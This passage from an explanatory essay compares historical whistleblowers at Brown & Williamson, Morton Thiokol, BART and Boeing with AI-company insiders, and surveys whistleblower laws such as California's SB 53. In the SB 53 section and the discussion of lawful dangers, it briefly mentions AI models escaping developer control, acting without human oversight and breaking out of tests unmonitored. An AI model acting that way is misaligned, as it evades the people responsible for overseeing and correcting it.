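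### Wigand's severance

When Brown & Williamson dismissed Wigand in March 1993, he signed a confidentiality agreement to get his severance benefits, including health insurance. One of his daughters needed expensive daily care. Frontline's *anatomy of a decision* records that the company sued him that September and suspended the benefits, claiming he had broken the agreement by discussing his severance terms with another executive. According to the *Vanity Fair* profile reposted by Muckraker Farm, he had complained about the package to a friend at the company.

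Wigand got his benefits back in November by signing a stricter agreement that bound him for life. Brown & Williamson knew by then that the Justice Department wanted his testimony about Philip Morris's work on a cigarette less likely to start fires. He testified that a safe cigarette was impossible and that, as far as he knew, Brown & Williamson had never committed fraud. He later said he had followed advice from the company's lawyers.

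The second agreement delayed Wigand's television interview but did not stop him from helping the Food and Drug Administration in 1994. He told Lowell Bergman, a producer at *60 Minutes*, that he could not discuss Brown & Williamson until his severance ended in March 1995, and he recorded his interview that August. He said that if the company "had just left me alone, I probably would have gone away".

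### The interview that CBS held back

On 12 September 1995 Ellen Kaden, the chief lawyer at CBS, warned the programme's leaders that Brown & Williamson could sue the network for tortious interference, or wrongfully inducing someone to break a contract with another party. Proving that Wigand's story was true would have defeated a libel claim, but it would help much less here, because the dispute would be about whether CBS had persuaded him to break his agreement. The company could also claim larger losses if his disclosures were more damaging.

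The Los Angeles Times television review *‘60 Minutes’ Strikes a Match but Blows It Out* pointed out that Wigand had signed the agreement and CBS had not. CBS was still exposed to a claim of tortious interference, which is brought against outsiders to a contract. It had also paid Wigand about $12,000 to interpret Philip Morris papers for an earlier story, and its lawyers had discussed covering his costs if someone sued him for libel. Brown & Williamson could have described both as inducements.

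The network had just seen how expensive such a fight could be. Philip Morris had sued ABC for $10 billion over a report that it added nicotine to cigarettes, and in August ABC apologised and agreed to pay legal fees, which came to about $15 million. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, far more than a single broadcast was likely to earn.

But Brown & Williamson had not threatened to sue CBS, and some people at the network had other reasons to avoid trouble. CBS was about to sell itself to Westinghouse for $5.4 billion, and Kaden stood to receive $1.2 million from the deal, according to Frontline. CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, had a son who ran the cigarette maker Lorillard and was one of the seven executives under investigation for perjury. Laurence Tisch said he learned of the decision from the newspapers. An outside lawyer broadly agreed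 with Kaden about the legal risk, so her fear may well have been genuine. Bergman told the American Journalism Review that the network's chief lawyer had never before intervened personally in a *60 Minutes* story.

Kaden made her final decision on 2 October. On 12 November *60 Minutes* broadcast a cut version that did not identify Wigand, and its correspondent Mike Wallace told viewers that he and his colleagues were "dismayed" by management's decision. Five days later the New York *Daily News* used a copy of the script to name him. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for talking to CBS and obtained a Kentucky court order to stop him from saying more. He testified in Mississippi on 29 November anyway, after his lawyer reportedly warned him he could go to jail when he got home.

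*The Wall Street Journal* published that deposition on 26 January 1996, and CBS broadcast the full interview on 4 February, having delayed it for several months for fear of a lawsuit. The delay had not kept the substance secret. The *Journal* had already reported on the industry's use of ammonia in October, two weeks after Kaden's decision, with Wigand's anonymous help.

Less prominent insiders might not have found another outlet. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (1996), Senator Frank Lautenberg warned that if cigarette companies could intimidate two major networks, smaller news organisations would find it even harder to report on them.

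### The 500-page dossier

Brown & Williamson also investigated Wigand. It hired a Washington detective agency, Investigative Group Inc., and a New York publicist, John Scanlon. Time's *Tobacco Blues* reports that the detectives visited Wigand's first wife, tried to find their 22-year-old daughter and called at the home of a former colleague, Carl Alfarano.

A 500-page file, *The Misconduct of Jeffrey S. Wigand Available in the Public Record*, accused Wigand of shoplifting and beating his wife. It also noted that he had once sent a knife back to its maker for repair, and its fraud allegations included a $95.20 claim for dry cleaning.

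Scanlon passed the allegations to journalists, including his friend Don Hewitt, who ran *60 Minutes* and at first took them seriously. After the *Journal* published the deposition, Brown & Williamson's legal team gave the paper the whole file. The paper's reporters investigated the allegations, and an investigator hired by Wigand's side spent seven hours reviewing the file with one of them. On 1 February the *Journal* reported that many of the serious allegations rested on "scanty or contradictory evidence" and that some, including the claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting, were "demonstrably untrue". Gordon Smith, a lawyer speaking for Brown & Williamson, told CBS that the file contained no material inaccuracies.

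Some of what the detectives reported had a basis in fact. Wigand had been charged with shoplifting a bottle of liquor but not convicted, and he and his wife gave conflicting accounts of a violent night in 1994. The section of the dossier most relevant to his reliability as a witness covered his inconsistent sworn statements about fire-safe cigarettes. Wigand said that his severance agreement still bound him when he first testified, and that he later learned more from Philip Morris's papers. If so, his former employer's contract helped produce the contradiction that its lawyers then used against him.

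The campaign backfired with journalists. Hewitt decided it had to be part of the story, and the February broadcast gave it almost as much attention as the cigarettes. The Justice Department began investigating whether Brown & Williamson and Scanlon had tried to intimidate a witness. But speaking out still hurt Wigand badly. His salary had fallen from $300,000 to $30,000 as a schoolteacher, and his wife filed for divorce. The company's lawsuit against him was still pending that July, although The Duke Chronicle's *Big Tobacco's Insider* (1999) reports that the company eventually dropped the case.

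Alfarano thought Brown & Williamson wanted "to send a signal to anybody else who's thinking about testifying". By early 1996 nobody at the company had publicly supported Wigand or even contacted him to encourage him. The campaign against him may have frightened his old colleagues, but three former Philip Morris employees still came forward that March.

### Reassignment at Morton Thiokol

Thiokol put pressure on its engineers less openly. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Roger Boisjoly recalls that before their first hearing, company lawyers advised him and his colleagues to answer only yes or no and to volunteer nothing. Charles Locke, who ran the parent company, later told Congress that it had advised employees to tell the truth. Both accounts could be accurate, since a truthful yes or no can still leave out important facts.

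Boisjoly ignored the advice and handed a packet of his memos to a member of the Rogers Commission. By mid-March 1986, he writes, the company was keeping him away from NASA while telling him how important he was to the redesign of the joint. Other people presented his technical information to NASA, sometimes after changing it without his knowledge. On 1 May Ed Garrison, the head of Thiokol's aerospace business, scolded him for airing the company's dirty laundry.

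The next day Boisjoly and Allan McDonald described their new jobs to the commission in a closed session. "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job," McDonald said, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. William Rogers, the chairman, called the suggestion of retaliation "shocking" and said the two men should be promoted. Garrison replied that the company had changed many people's duties but had demoted nobody. Locke said McDonald's job changed because he had spoken harshly about NASA, and the company had to avoid friction with the agency during the redesign.

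The commission then published the testimony. The Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished* reports that more than 30 senators protested in a letter and that NASA's inspector general opened an investigation. Locke made things worse by telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the situation would change once the commission finished. He said the company did not pay people "to wander around the country gossiping". Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution that threatened Thiokol's future work for NASA. The Congressional Record Index's *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986) lists it as a temporary ban on contracts until it was determined how the company had treated its whistleblowers.

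Thiokol gave way. KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) says that it promoted McDonald to vice-president and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. According to Boisjoly, however, McDonald only got his old job back, and the people responsible for the original design directed the new one. The vice-presidency may have come later, because in June 1986 the company was still introducing McDonald to Congress as the director of a task force. He stayed at the company until 2001.

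Boisjoly stayed at work only until July. Some colleagues believed that the engineers' testimony was hurting the company, and he could no longer bear the hostility. He went on sick leave and then long-term disability pay, at 60 per cent of his salary. Congress could threaten a contract to get an engineer's duties restored, but it could not make his colleagues welcome him back.

### OpenAI's exit terms

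OpenAI discouraged departing employees from criticizing it by threatening to take back vested shares, which they had already earned. They could lose the shares by refusing to sign the exit agreement or by breaking it later. According to AIWI, departing staff had faced such terms since 2017. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox report that the ban on criticism lasted for the rest of a person's life. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called the threat to take back vested shares "egregious and unusual".

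Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which banned criticism of the company. He risked losing about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, which news outlets estimated at $1.7 million to $2 million. He disclosed this in an online comment on 11 May 2024. Vox published its first article on the agreements six days later, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Sam Altman posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. OpenAI then removed the ban from the agreement and promised to release former employees from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

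OpenAI's point that it had never taken anyone's shares is a weak defence, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if everyone complies. By one estimate, more than 500 people may have signed the agreement, and Kokotajlo seems to have been the first to refuse. Many of those who signed may have had no criticism to make. But they were also barred from mentioning the agreement, so for about seven years outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they were afraid.

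The evidence against Altman's claim that he did not know about the threat included incorporation papers dated April 2023 with his signature, Business Insider reported. The signature does not prove that he read the clause. In April 2025, however, Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, had stated in a court declaration that Altman "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, but he made the accusation formally and under his own name.

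In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally prevented staff from warning regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about it, but no action by the commission has become public. The same month, one of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that its standard severance agreement had contained a similar ban on criticism, and said the company had begun removing it in June and would not enforce it.

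Jacob Coxon's case suggests that these changes mattered. In September 2026, while he still owned shares in OpenAI, he publicly accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Under the old terms, he would probably have had to choose between making the accusation and keeping the shares.

### Pressure on AI insiders since 2025

There is much less evidence of retaliation against AI insiders since then, and most of it concerns OpenAI. AIWI's *Case Studies* reports that the company built a tool that searched internal messages and e-mails to identify which employees had access to leaked information. The tool did not prevent a leak later in 2026 that revealed two employees' warnings about poor monitoring.

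OpenAI has also subpoenaed non-profit groups that criticise it. Subpoenas helped open the tobacco companies' files, but a small charity may have to spend much of its budget answering one, even if it has nothing to hide. OpenAI, which was in a legal battle with Elon Musk, said it wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. A litigant can reasonably ask that, but the subpoenas may still discourage people from helping a whistleblower.

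Dismissals are harder to interpret. To show retaliation, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 would need evidence that the company dismissed them because of their concerns, such as a manager's message or a sudden change in their performance reviews.

AI insiders have generally had better career prospects than Wigand. Of the seven people who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter by name, Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic, and Jacob Hilton runs a research centre. Before Wigand joined Brown & Williamson, friends told him that nobody could go back from tobacco to health care. A safety researcher who leaves one AI company can join a competitor or a non-profit, at least while demand for such people is high. But these seven felt able to give their names, so they may have had better prospects than the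 six who signed anonymously.

| Defector | What the company used | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wigand | Health insurance, lawsuits, a court order, detectives | Spoke in public after his severance ended; the company later dropped its suit |
| McDonald | Loss of his staff and of contact with NASA | Regained his position after protests in Congress |
| Boisjoly | Exclusion from the redesign | Left within six months of the accident |
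| Kokotajlo | Vested shares | Refused to sign; OpenAI promised not to cancel them |

Brown & Williamson had to pay lawyers and detectives, whose work left evidence that reporters could find. Threatening someone's shares costs a company almost nothing and can work without anyone else noticing. Ordinary vesting schedules can also keep employees quiet. Coxon lost his Anthropic shares because he left before they vested, not as a punishment, but a colleague with a larger sum about to vest would have had a strong reason to stay quiet for a few more months.

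### What companies may reasonably keep secret

An AI company has good reasons to stop employees from publishing everything they know. Its most valuable secrets include training methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A competitor could use them to catch up, and a criminal who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. An employee who published details of an unrepaired security flaw, even as a warning, could help someone exploit it. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, accept that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor.

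Those reasons support a confidentiality agreement but not a ban on criticism. A former employee who uses only published facts to call OpenAI reckless gives no secret away. The confidentiality agreement Kokotajlo signed when he joined still bound him, so OpenAI did not need the exit terms to protect its technology.

Disclosure is hardest when the confidential information is itself dangerous, such as the details of a test showing that a model can break into a power company's network. The public may need to know the result, but publishing the method could be dangerous. An insider could give the details to a government agency in confidence, as Wigand did with the FDA. But Bullock and Arnold point out that even an unenforceable agreement can deter people, because they fear being sued. A company that wants staff to use confidential channels therefore has to state plainly that its agreements allow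 it. AIWI reports that in a January 2026 index of company policies, only Anthropic received full marks for such a statement on safety concerns, while Meta and xAI scored zero.

### Whether retaliation made the defectors more believable

Richard Scruggs, Wigand's lawyer, argued that the efforts to discredit his client were "directly proportional to the damage they know his testimony can do". He may have been right about the damage, but a company has as much reason to attack damaging testimony when it is false as when it is true. The *Journal*'s investigation helped Wigand by dispelling many of the charges against his character. It did not test his claims about cigarettes, for which the company's own papers were much better evidence.

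People believed McDonald before the retaliation. His evidence in February had changed the direction of the commission's inquiry weeks before he and Boisjoly lost their duties. The attempt to sideline them gained them sympathy and political protection and gave Congress a reason to distrust Thiokol's management.

In OpenAI's case, too, the exposure damaged the company's credibility more than it confirmed Kokotajlo's warning. The agreements showed that OpenAI had bought its employees' silence with money they had already earned, but not whether his forecasts were accurate. They also meant that the lack of complaints from former staff could no longer be taken as a sign that the company was safe.

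## Professional codes and whistleblower laws as backing for dissenters

Allan McDonald regained his position because senators protested, and reporters cleared Jeffrey Wigand of many of the charges in his former employer's dossier. An unknown engineer can't count on that kind of help, but codes of ethics make speaking up a professional duty, and whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish it. Both help most when someone reports a broken rule, whereas AI insiders mostly warn about things that are legal.

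### Public safety in the engineering codes

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, begins its code with the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". "Paramount" means this duty comes before loyalty to an employer. An engineer whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also makes public safety paramount, and its members promise "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment".

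The NSPE code also requires engineers to serve their employers faithfully and to keep employers' information confidential unless the law or the code allows disclosure. It therefore supports going to a regulator much more clearly than going to a newspaper. It offers little help when competent engineers disagree about whether a danger exists.

A society can expel a member who breaks its code, but the member can usually carry on working. State boards have more power, because they license professional engineers and can revoke the licence for misconduct. Plans for a bridge or public building generally need a licensed engineer's signature and seal, so an engineer who refuses to sign can hold up the project. McDonald's refusal to sign the Challenger launch recommendation did not hold up the launch, because a manager could sign in his place. Most American engineers have no licence, since states commonly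 exempt people who work for manufacturers.

### The BART engineers

The main test of the codes came from Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system that opened around San Francisco in September 1972. The contractor Westinghouse was developing the automatic control system for its trains, which ran at up to 80 miles an hour. Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* describes how three BART engineers came to distrust Westinghouse's work. Unger campaigned for them inside the IEEE, so his account is sympathetic.

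Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, and Max Blankenzee, a programmer, complained that no group was overseeing how the control and propulsion systems would work together. Their managers told them not to make trouble. Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer who monitored the contractors' installation and testing, reported sloppy work and got no response.

In November 1971 the three took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. According to Friedlander's *Case Three Engineers vs BART*, Hjortsvang later called this a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention and thought the worst outcome would be for Helix to go public. Helix raised the matter at a board meeting without naming them, and the board rejected their position by a large majority. Managers soon worked out who had talked to him. On 2 March 1972 the general manager dismissed all three, accusing them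 of disloyalty.

On 2 October, three weeks after the first passengers boarded, a short circuit in a transistor corrupted a speed command. A train approaching Fremont station sped up when it should have slowed down and ran past the end of the line. A few people were hurt, but nobody died.

A train control system should stop the train when a part fails, and somebody should have checked that this one did, although one faulty component does not prove that a whole project is badly run. After the crash, the state senate appointed a committee of three distinguished engineers, who found that the design of the train control was below standard. That finding vindicated the three dissenters better than the crash did, because their complaint was about the quality of the engineering.

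Only Bruder is known to have held a licence, which gave him a professional society to turn to. Before the board meeting, he telephoned William Jones, president of the California Society of Professional Engineers. Two members of a local chapter reviewed the evidence and agreed with the main points. The society then sent the state senate a critical report on BART, but BART's managers refused to discuss the dismissals.

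In November 1972, after the crash, some of the society's officers, including Jones, charged the local chapter with unethical conduct, citing a rule in the code against criticising other engineers. The society's board threw out the charge and commended the chapter for protecting the public, but the society dropped the case by the end of the year. Unger attributes this to pressure from members who worked for the large firms building BART.

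The IEEE took longer to back the three, who were suing BART for $885,000. In March 1974 its committee on the social implications of technology asked the board to support them. The board commissioned an *amicus curiae* brief, a submission from an outsider that advises a court on a point of law, and filed it in January 1975. In the brief, the IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract implicitly forbids the employer to dismiss the engineer for sincerely trying to protect public safety as professional ethics require. It took no position on the facts of the case.

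The engineers settled soon afterwards for a reported $75,000 ($25,000 each before any legal costs), less than 9 per cent of what they had asked for. Because they settled, no judge ruled on the IEEE's argument in their case, although lawyers used it in later ones. The three took between one and two years to rebuild their careers.

In 1978 the IEEE committee gave them its first award for outstanding service in the public interest. That year the IEEE also set up a way for members to ask for help if an employer punished them for following the IEEE's code. Roger Boisjoly also received his main professional honour late, in 1988, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He had stopped working at Thiokol two years earlier and never returned to building rockets. A professional society can say publicly that an engineer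 behaved well, which may help with the next employer, but it can't make the previous employer take the engineer back.

### The laws for nuclear and aviation workers

American employers can normally dismiss people for almost any reason, but whistleblower laws make exceptions. Under modern federal laws, a worker has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the worker anyway.

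Congress passed a law protecting nuclear whistleblowers in 1978, two years after the General Electric engineers and Robert Pollard resigned. Courts disagreed about whether it covered workers who had complained only to their employer, until Congress amended it in 1992 to include them. The amended law is still in force, but complaints under it appear hard to win. In recent federal figures, two of 159 succeeded.

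Aviation workers gained similar protection in 2000 under a law known as AIR21. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, explain that a worker who suffers retaliation has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. They like that employees may refuse work they reasonably believe would break aviation rules, but criticise the department's slowness, citing an investigation of one Boeing employee's complaint that took nearly four years.

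Both laws mainly protect people who report violations. Safety rules in these two industries are so detailed that a specific danger often violates one of them, which makes this limit less restrictive. Dale Bridenbaugh's complaint about the Mark I containment would probably have qualified, since the plants had lost a safety margin that federal regulations required. Pollard's point about the valves at Indian Point would probably have qualified too if the law had covered the regulator's own staff. Gregory Minor's fear that nuclear power endangered all life on the planet was not a report of a violation. AI has far fewer rules, so a law with the same wording would protect fewer of its insiders.

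### California's SB 53

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical company that releases a model even though its tests show that the model can give a terrorist very effective help with a biological weapon. If no law forbade the release, California's general whistleblower law would not protect an employee who told the government about it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed that September and in effect since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It forbids AI developers from punishing a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The threshold, the same as in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage,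 in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

An employee may also report any breach of SB 53 itself, and this may be the more useful protection. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company promises a particular test in its framework and then skips it, that is a violation the employee can prove with a document, without having to persuade anyone that the model is dangerous.

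The large companies must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that they must update the employee who made the report monthly on the investigation and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter. Such a channel would have been little help to Brian Russell at Thiokol at 11 p.m. on the night before a launch, but it could have gotten the two OpenAI employees' warnings about monitoring past the executives who set them aside.

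The Institute for Law & AI found a flaw in a draft of the act. The draft banned any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented whistleblowing, which might not have covered a non-disclosure agreement with one person. The Legislature added contracts to the final act, so a company could not use exit terms like OpenAI's to stop a protected report.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises other late changes that weakened the law by narrowing who qualifies for protection. The draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final text covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, almost certainly qualifies, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably did not. An outside auditor of the kind the White House has told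 developers to hire would not qualify either, although a good auditor may learn more about a model's failures than most of the company's staff.

The threshold excludes serious complaints too. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. Even if she is right, SB 53 would be unlikely to help her, because harm to children using a chatbot does not fit its definition of a catastrophe.

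*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois already had a broader whistleblower law, which protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths. An ordinary worker in Illinois therefore has wider protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law than a safety researcher in California.

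### The federal bill and the European rules

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use a standard close to the one in Illinois. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) says the bill would cover current and former employees who disclose lawbreaking or a failure to respond to substantial dangers from AI. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

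The bill would also protect reports of security flaws that could let outsiders steal a model. William Saunders told Congress, one of the recipients the bill allows, that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have taken the company's most advanced models. His claim would fit this provision well.

Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no action on the bill in the year after the Senate sent it to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

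The European Union already has a general whistleblower law, a 2019 directive that covers employees, former employees and contractors who report breaches of EU law. They can also report conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its letter. Since August 2026 the directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

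The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. But an employee in California would find it hard to enforce European rights against an American employer.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Reports it protects | Who may receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear law (1978) | In force | Violations of nuclear safety law | Employer, government |
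| AIR21 (2000) | In force | Violations of air safety law | Employer, federal government |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | In force | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of the act | Employer, state attorney general, federal authorities |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Lawbreaking, substantial and specific dangers, security flaws | Employer, federal government |
| EU directive and AI Act | In force | Breaches of EU law, including its purpose | Employer, authorities; the public in some cases |

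### Warnings about lawful dangers

Workers who voice a disputed judgement about a lawful activity can fall outside several legal protections. Forty-four American states let workers sue employers who fire them for acting in the public interest, but Wilson and colleagues note that courts have wanted the worker to identify a specific law the employer broke. Federal law lets a person give trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

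The federal bill does not require that the danger disclosed be illegal, but it does require that it be "substantial and specific." Bullock and Arnold expect that this would exclude fears of highly speculative future harm. The bill would also exclude disclosures to the media. Coxon's posts would be excluded on both grounds, because they were public and predicted what models that had not yet been built might do.

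There are good reasons to limit which predictions the law protects. If it protected all of them, a company would struggle to dismiss an underperforming employee who had once called its product dangerous, and a judge would have to decide whether a fear of extinction was sincere. The worker's belief generally has to be reasonable, not correct, and an AI insider can show that it is reasonable by pointing to senior colleagues who share it. The requirement to be "specific" is harder to meet, though an insider who reports that a model broke out of its test on a certain date while nobody was monitoring it would meet it easily.

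Federal employees have had this kind of protection since 1978, and it can cover disclosures to the press. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off long flights during a hijacking alert. The government dismissed him in 2006, and the Supreme Court did not rule in his favour until 2015. His warning that a staffing decision was dangerous is much closer to what AI insiders do than reporting a fraud is.

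### What AI researchers have instead of a licence

Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, and no board can stop a reckless researcher from doing it. American licensing authorities introduced an examination for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had sat it. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, members should report signs of risk and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The code also includes a warning that misguided reports can do harm. An AI company can ignore the code without losing the right to operate.

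A licence would help most if the law required an independent professional to approve a model before its release, because a refusal would then have consequences. A board that licenses bridge engineers can test them on methods the profession agrees will keep a bridge standing, but Samuel Marks of Anthropic says researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, so an AI board would have no comparable standard. It could still set narrower requirements, such as honest reporting of test results. The BART case also suggests that a professional society will struggle to confront its members' employers, and a handful of companies employ many of the leading AI researchers.

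In practice, AI researchers rely on finding new jobs easily, on colleagues who publicly endorse their warnings, and on groups such as AIWI that offer advice. They are less familiar with the legal channels. In an anonymous survey by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee reported having "no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" in government and believing that using them would have broken a confidentiality agreement. Another thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a formal channel. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect such a tip.

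## Boeing's whistleblowers and the AI departures of 2024

Aviation, unlike the AI industry, has a federal agency that must approve a product before anyone can sell it. Boeing's whistleblowers and OpenAI's departing staff faced the same Congress and press in the spring of 2024, so comparing them gives some idea of how much a regulator helps an insider. Boeing's troubles had begun several years earlier with a piece of software.

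### The 737 MAX and its flight-control software

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an airliner the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified fifty years earlier. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward, which could tip the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor near the nose indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manuals.

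The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how one crew came close to exposing the fault in time. On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the next flight MCAS forced the nose down, but an off-duty pilot in the spare seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, which saved the flight. The captain reported several warnings after landing but did not mention that the crew had cut the power.

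The following day, with a different crew, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft fell into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

### What Ewbank and Pierson had said

Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on Boeing's flight decks, resigned in 2015 in protest at the MAX's design. He and some colleagues had wanted to add synthetic airspeed, a system already on the 787 that estimates an aircraft's speed from other instruments and helps detect false readings.

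Boeing's own files support Ewbank's account. In February 2013 a company pilot warned by e-mail that making the system standard would "likely jeopardize" Boeing's aim of sparing airlines the cost of simulator training. An internal paper of March 2014 nevertheless recommended making it standard, because the 737 was the only Boeing model that could not replace false air data on a display with correct data. Managers rejected the recommendation. Ewbank is the only source for the most quoted part of his story, that his manager told him "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

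Whether synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes is less certain. The House committee's staff thought it might have given the Lion Air crew another clue, but the Ethiopian pilots diagnosed the fault correctly and still crashed. Ewbank argued more convincingly that the checks behind synthetic airspeed would have stopped other systems from acting on a bad reading. He called the lack of such a check in MCAS "unconscionable", but he did so in an ethics complaint on 29 April 2019, after both crashes, when he was working for Boeing again.

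Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, did put a warning in writing four months before the first crash. Boeing was raising MAX production there from 47 aircraft a month to 52. In June 2018 he e-mailed the head of the 737 programme, recommending that Boeing stop the line and saying he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He retired that summer. After the Lion Air crash, he wrote to the chief executive and then to the board.

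In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), Pierson describes "relentless schedule pressure", tired workers and an unusual number of defects. He also counted 13 other safety incidents on new MAX aircraft, 11 of them in the five months between the crashes. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many incidents a new fleet of that size normally has.

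Investigators have not agreed that the factory caused either crash. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 blamed production defects for the failed sensor, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit it. Pierson had not warned about MCAS, the flaw common to both accidents. He was right that the factory was in trouble, which became much clearer in 2024.

### The certification law of December 2020

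Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the MAX. The FAA had authorised about 1,500 of them to act on its behalf, and in early 2021 the office that supervised them had 25 engineers and technical project managers, or one for every 60.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, 26 months after the first crash. The law requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf. Before delegating work on critical systems, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff, whose coverage was unclear when Ewbank resigned.

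The Senate committee's staff credit five insiders, including Ewbank and Pierson, with information that shaped the bill. The staff had an interest in praising their own witnesses, but several provisions closely match the witnesses' complaints, so the insiders' effect on policy is better documented than any Jacob Coxon's supporters can yet show. Congress almost certainly would not have acted without the 346 deaths.

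The FAA was slow to comply, and missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough engineers. In a survey that year, 35 per cent of responding Boeing employees who acted for the agency raised concerns about undue influence on their work.

### The door panel and the deaths of two whistleblowers

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off, but nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the Renton factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Boeing's procedures required a record whenever workers opened such a panel, but the company could not produce one for this panel.

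The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day and on 24 January barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month.

Two Boeing whistleblowers died that spring. John Barnett, a former quality manager at the 787 factory in South Carolina, died on 9 March, during a week when lawyers were questioning him for his retaliation case against the company. Charleston police concluded that he had taken his own life and closed the case in May. Joshua Dean, a former auditor at Spirit AeroSystems, which built fuselages for the 737, died on 30 April after a sudden severe infection. No authority found evidence of foul play in either death, though many people online suspected murder.

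The suspicion drew attention away from what the two had reported, though others had confirmed some of it. The FAA found in 2017 that Barnett's factory had lost track of at least 53 defective parts. Dean had reported wrongly drilled holes in a bulkhead that helps keep the cabin pressurised. Spirit dismissed him in April 2023 and publicly acknowledged the defect that August.

### Sam Salehpour and the gaps in the 787

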